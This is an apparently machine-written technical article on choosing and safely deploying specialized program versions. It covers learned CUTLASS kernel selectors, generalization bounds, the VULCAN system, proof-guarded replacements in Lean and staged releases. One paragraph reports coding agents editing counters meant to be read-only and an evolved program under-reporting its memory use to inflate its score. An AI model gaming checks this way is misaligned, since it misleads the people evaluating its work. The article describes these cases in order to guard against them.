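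*Hardware-Aware Features for CUTLASS Kernel Selection* (Chandran, Calotoiu and colleagues, 2026) chooses from a much larger set. CUTLASS, Nvidia's collection of building blocks for matrix kernels, allows about 61,000 valid kernels for one type of 16-bit multiplication. The researchers trained selectors on 4.9 million timed kernels. Besides the settings, the selectors received estimates of how each kernel would use the hardware, such as how much fast memory it needs and how full the last wave is. Computing these estimates doesn't require running the kernel.

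On 17 new shapes, each in four memory layouts, the best fixed kernel averaged 71% of the best speed. The first suggestion from Nvidia's selection tool lost 17.3% on average, while the best learned selector lost 6.2%, or 7.4% without the hardware estimates. The 6.2% is probably slightly too low, because Chandran and colleagues compared several ways of training the selector on these same test cases and reported the best result.

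A broader test on 8,000 unseen problems is more convincing. Half of them had dimensions that were largely absent from the training data. A similar selector was on average 1.14 times as fast as Nvidia's tool and was faster on about 80% of the problems. All these measurements come from one type of GPU, the GH200.

### Why more versions can make results worse

Adding a version can hurt, because a selector learned from a limited number of cases may choose the new version at the wrong time. A perfect selector would ignore the new version whenever it didn't help.

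Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, worked out how this risk grows. Their bound applies to algorithms with one adjustable parameter. For scores between 0 and 1, the gap between the average score on the training cases and the real mean is at most about

√( (d + κ · log t) / N ),

leaving out constant and smaller logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of training cases and κ is the number of versions. On any single case, the score changes in steps as the parameter varies, and t is the largest number of such steps. The complexity of the selector is d, its *Natarajan dimension*. This is the size of the largest group of cases for which one can name two versions per case and still find a selector in the permitted class for every combination of choices.

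A simple selector doesn't remove the risk. Balcan and colleagues give an example with d = 0, where the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into κ equal intervals. Version 1 always handles the first interval, version 2 the second, and so on, so the selector has nothing to learn. But someone still has to choose each version's parameter value, and only the training cases in that version's interval help. With 100 cases and ten versions, each choice rests on about ten cases. In this construction, the gap can be as large as about √(κ/N).

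The earlier bound for a fixed list of candidates gives concrete numbers. Suppose the list has 1,343 candidates, as on the Quadro, and the program always picks the best version in the set. With 95% confidence, keeping the gap below 0.05 for every possible set takes this many random cases:

| Versions shipped | Cases required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 7,000 |
| 10 | 12,100 |
| 15 | 16,800 |

A learned selector needs even more cases, about 139 for each bit of its description. These are worst-case figures, and real versions are similar enough that fewer cases will often be enough.

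Balcan and colleagues also tested the effect by running the optimizer CPLEX on integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The problems involved deciding which bids to accept in an auction, and came from two generators. CPLEX solves each problem by splitting it into a tree of smaller ones, so a smaller tree is better. One parameter influences which variable CPLEX splits on next.

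The researchers built their set of parameter values greedily. They started with the value that gave the lowest average tree size on 1,000 problems. They then repeatedly added the value that most reduced this average, assuming CPLEX used the best value in the set for each problem. Finally, they trained a selector to predict the tree size for each value from 140 properties of the problem.

With 200,000 training problems, test results kept improving as the set grew to ten values, although the gap between training and test results widened. With 100 or 1,000 training problems, test results improved at first and then got worse as the set grew to as many as 20 values. Each larger set contained all the values in the smaller ones, so the decline must have come from the selector's mistakes.

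Lawson's SYCL kernels showed the same pattern. The best decision tree did worse with 15 settings than with six. It is therefore safer to test the versions and the selector together on held-out cases and to add a version only if the combined result improves.

### Specializing on purpose

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) argue in *VULCAN* that many system programs should have rules made for a particular *instance*, meaning a combination of hardware, workload and goal, rather than one version that works everywhere. They ran 17 caching algorithms on 106 recorded workloads from different customers. No algorithm was the best on even half of the workloads, and the top algorithms changed with cache size.

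The Vulcan system has a language model write a rule for a declared instance. The evaluation cases then represent the job the rule is meant to do, so fitting them closely is the goal. The remaining risk is that the workload changes or the recording doesn't represent it well.

Specialized code also has to be safe. When a coding agent could edit a cache simulator freely, four of its ten programs changed counters that should have been read-only. Another released the same memory twice, a serious bug that the tests didn't trigger. In a separate evolutionary search, the best program reported less memory per object than it used, so the cache held more than its capacity and the score was too high.

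Vulcan prevents such errors by limiting what the model can write. The model writes only a small function that ranks the options or calculates a number, and developers write the code that stores the data and carries out the decision. The function must be written in Anvil, a restricted language without pointers, recursion or unlimited loops, so every valid Anvil program eventually stops and can't corrupt memory.

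The limits can also be too tight. In an earlier attempt, the model could only choose which of eight preselected objects to remove from the cache, and the result was hardly better than the standard rule that had preselected them.

With Vulcan, some specialized caching rules cut cache miss rates by up to half compared with existing rules. For scheduling jobs on discounted cloud machines, however, a general rule beat all the existing ones, so specialization isn't always necessary. Anvil's guarantees don't cover performance, so a safe caching rule can still remove the wrong objects when the workload changes.

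### A guard with a proof

A specialized version is easier to trust if the program uses it only where it is known to be correct. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, describe how to do this with a mathematical proof. Let f be the old function, g the specialized one, and P(x) a condition that the program can check, such as "the input has exactly 64 channels". The developer or an AI agent proves that

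f(x) = g(x) for every x that satisfies P(x).

The program then uses the *guarded replacement*

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds, and f(x) otherwise.

So h(x) = f(x) for every input. If P is too narrow, the program uses the fast code less often but never returns a different answer. GPT-5.5's 64-channel kernel had no such guard.

The check takes time at every call. If a share q of calls satisfies P, the guarded version saves on average

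q · (time of f − time of g) − time to check P.

If f takes 10 microseconds, g takes 6 and the check takes 0.5, adding the check and g reduces the average time when more than 12.5% of calls satisfy the condition. Comparing a dimension with 64 takes almost no time, but checking that a long list is sorted means reading the whole list.

Ye and colleagues propose guarded replacements but haven't tested them. In their experiments, AI agents optimized programs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and had to prove that the new code matched the old code on every input. The agents produced faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 small functions. The median speedup across all 189 was only 1.12x, although a few functions became thousands of times faster. In 17 complete applications that the researchers had translated into Lean, 47 of 51 test scenarios ran faster, and the average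 speedup across all 51 was 1.12x. The optimized applications still ran at about a seventh of the speed of the C, C++, Go or Rust originals.

These results show that agents can write such proofs, but there are four limits on what a proof guarantees:

- It doesn't cover speed or memory use. Two of the four kinds of hidden weakness that AIChilles looks for are therefore still possible, and so is a crash caused by running out of memory.
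- It shows only that the new code matches the old code. If f has a bug, h has the same bug.
- It relies on Lean's compiler and runtime system to carry out the program correctly.
- Exact equality is too strict for many programs, including GPU kernels that round differently and heuristics that give different answers. Ye and colleagues suggest proving a weaker relation in such cases, such as a limit on the error, but a relation that is too weak could allow real mistakes.

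### Guarding speed and releasing in stages

Since the proof doesn't cover speed, the program needs a second guard, Q(x), based on timings. The program uses g only if both P(x) and Q(x) hold. Q doesn't affect the results, so a mistake in it can only make the program slower. Q can therefore be a rough rule learned from data, and the operators can change it at any time without a new proof.

A simple form of Q is a table. The developer divides the inputs into ranges, for example by doubling each dimension, and times both versions on held-out cases in each range. The table allows the new version only where it is faster by more than the timing noise. Ranges with no measurements, such as sizes larger than any tested, use the old version, so evolved programs that slow down sharply on large inputs would never run on untested sizes.

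For code that can be stopped safely, a time limit gives stronger protection. The program starts the new version and switches to the old one if the new one hasn't finished within the limit. If the limit equals the old version's usual time, a call takes at most about twice as long as before. A time limit doesn't suit GPU kernels well, because they are hard to interrupt.

If the old and new versions of a heuristic can give different answers, the program can run both and keep the better result, provided it can compare them quickly. The result is then never worse than the old version's, but the program has to do the work of both.

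A staged release limits the damage from anything these guards miss:

1. Start with the background comparison described earlier, but with the roles reversed, so that the old version still answers every request.
2. Use the new version for 1% of requests, chosen at random. Compare the two versions separately for each range of inputs and each type of machine.
3. Increase the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%. Wait at each stage until the sample includes the workloads that occur only at certain times, such as monthly reports.
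4. Set the limits for switching back beforehand, and make the switch automatic. Base it on many calls, since a single slow call may be noise.
5. Keep the old version installed after the release is complete.

Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and the new version fails on one in 1,000. A full release would cause about 1,000 failures on the first day, while a 1% release would cause about ten, which is usually enough to notice the problem. If a day at 1% passes without failures, the zero-failure rule puts the failure rate below about 0.03% for similar requests.

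Each additional version also adds testing, because all the versions and the boundaries between them need retesting whenever the compiler or hardware changes. If the guard sends inputs with up to 1,024 rows to one version and larger inputs to another, the tests should include 1,023, 1,024 and 1,025 rows. When two versions perform almost equally well on the inputs they handle, removing one reduces the testing and the chance that the selector picks the wrong version.
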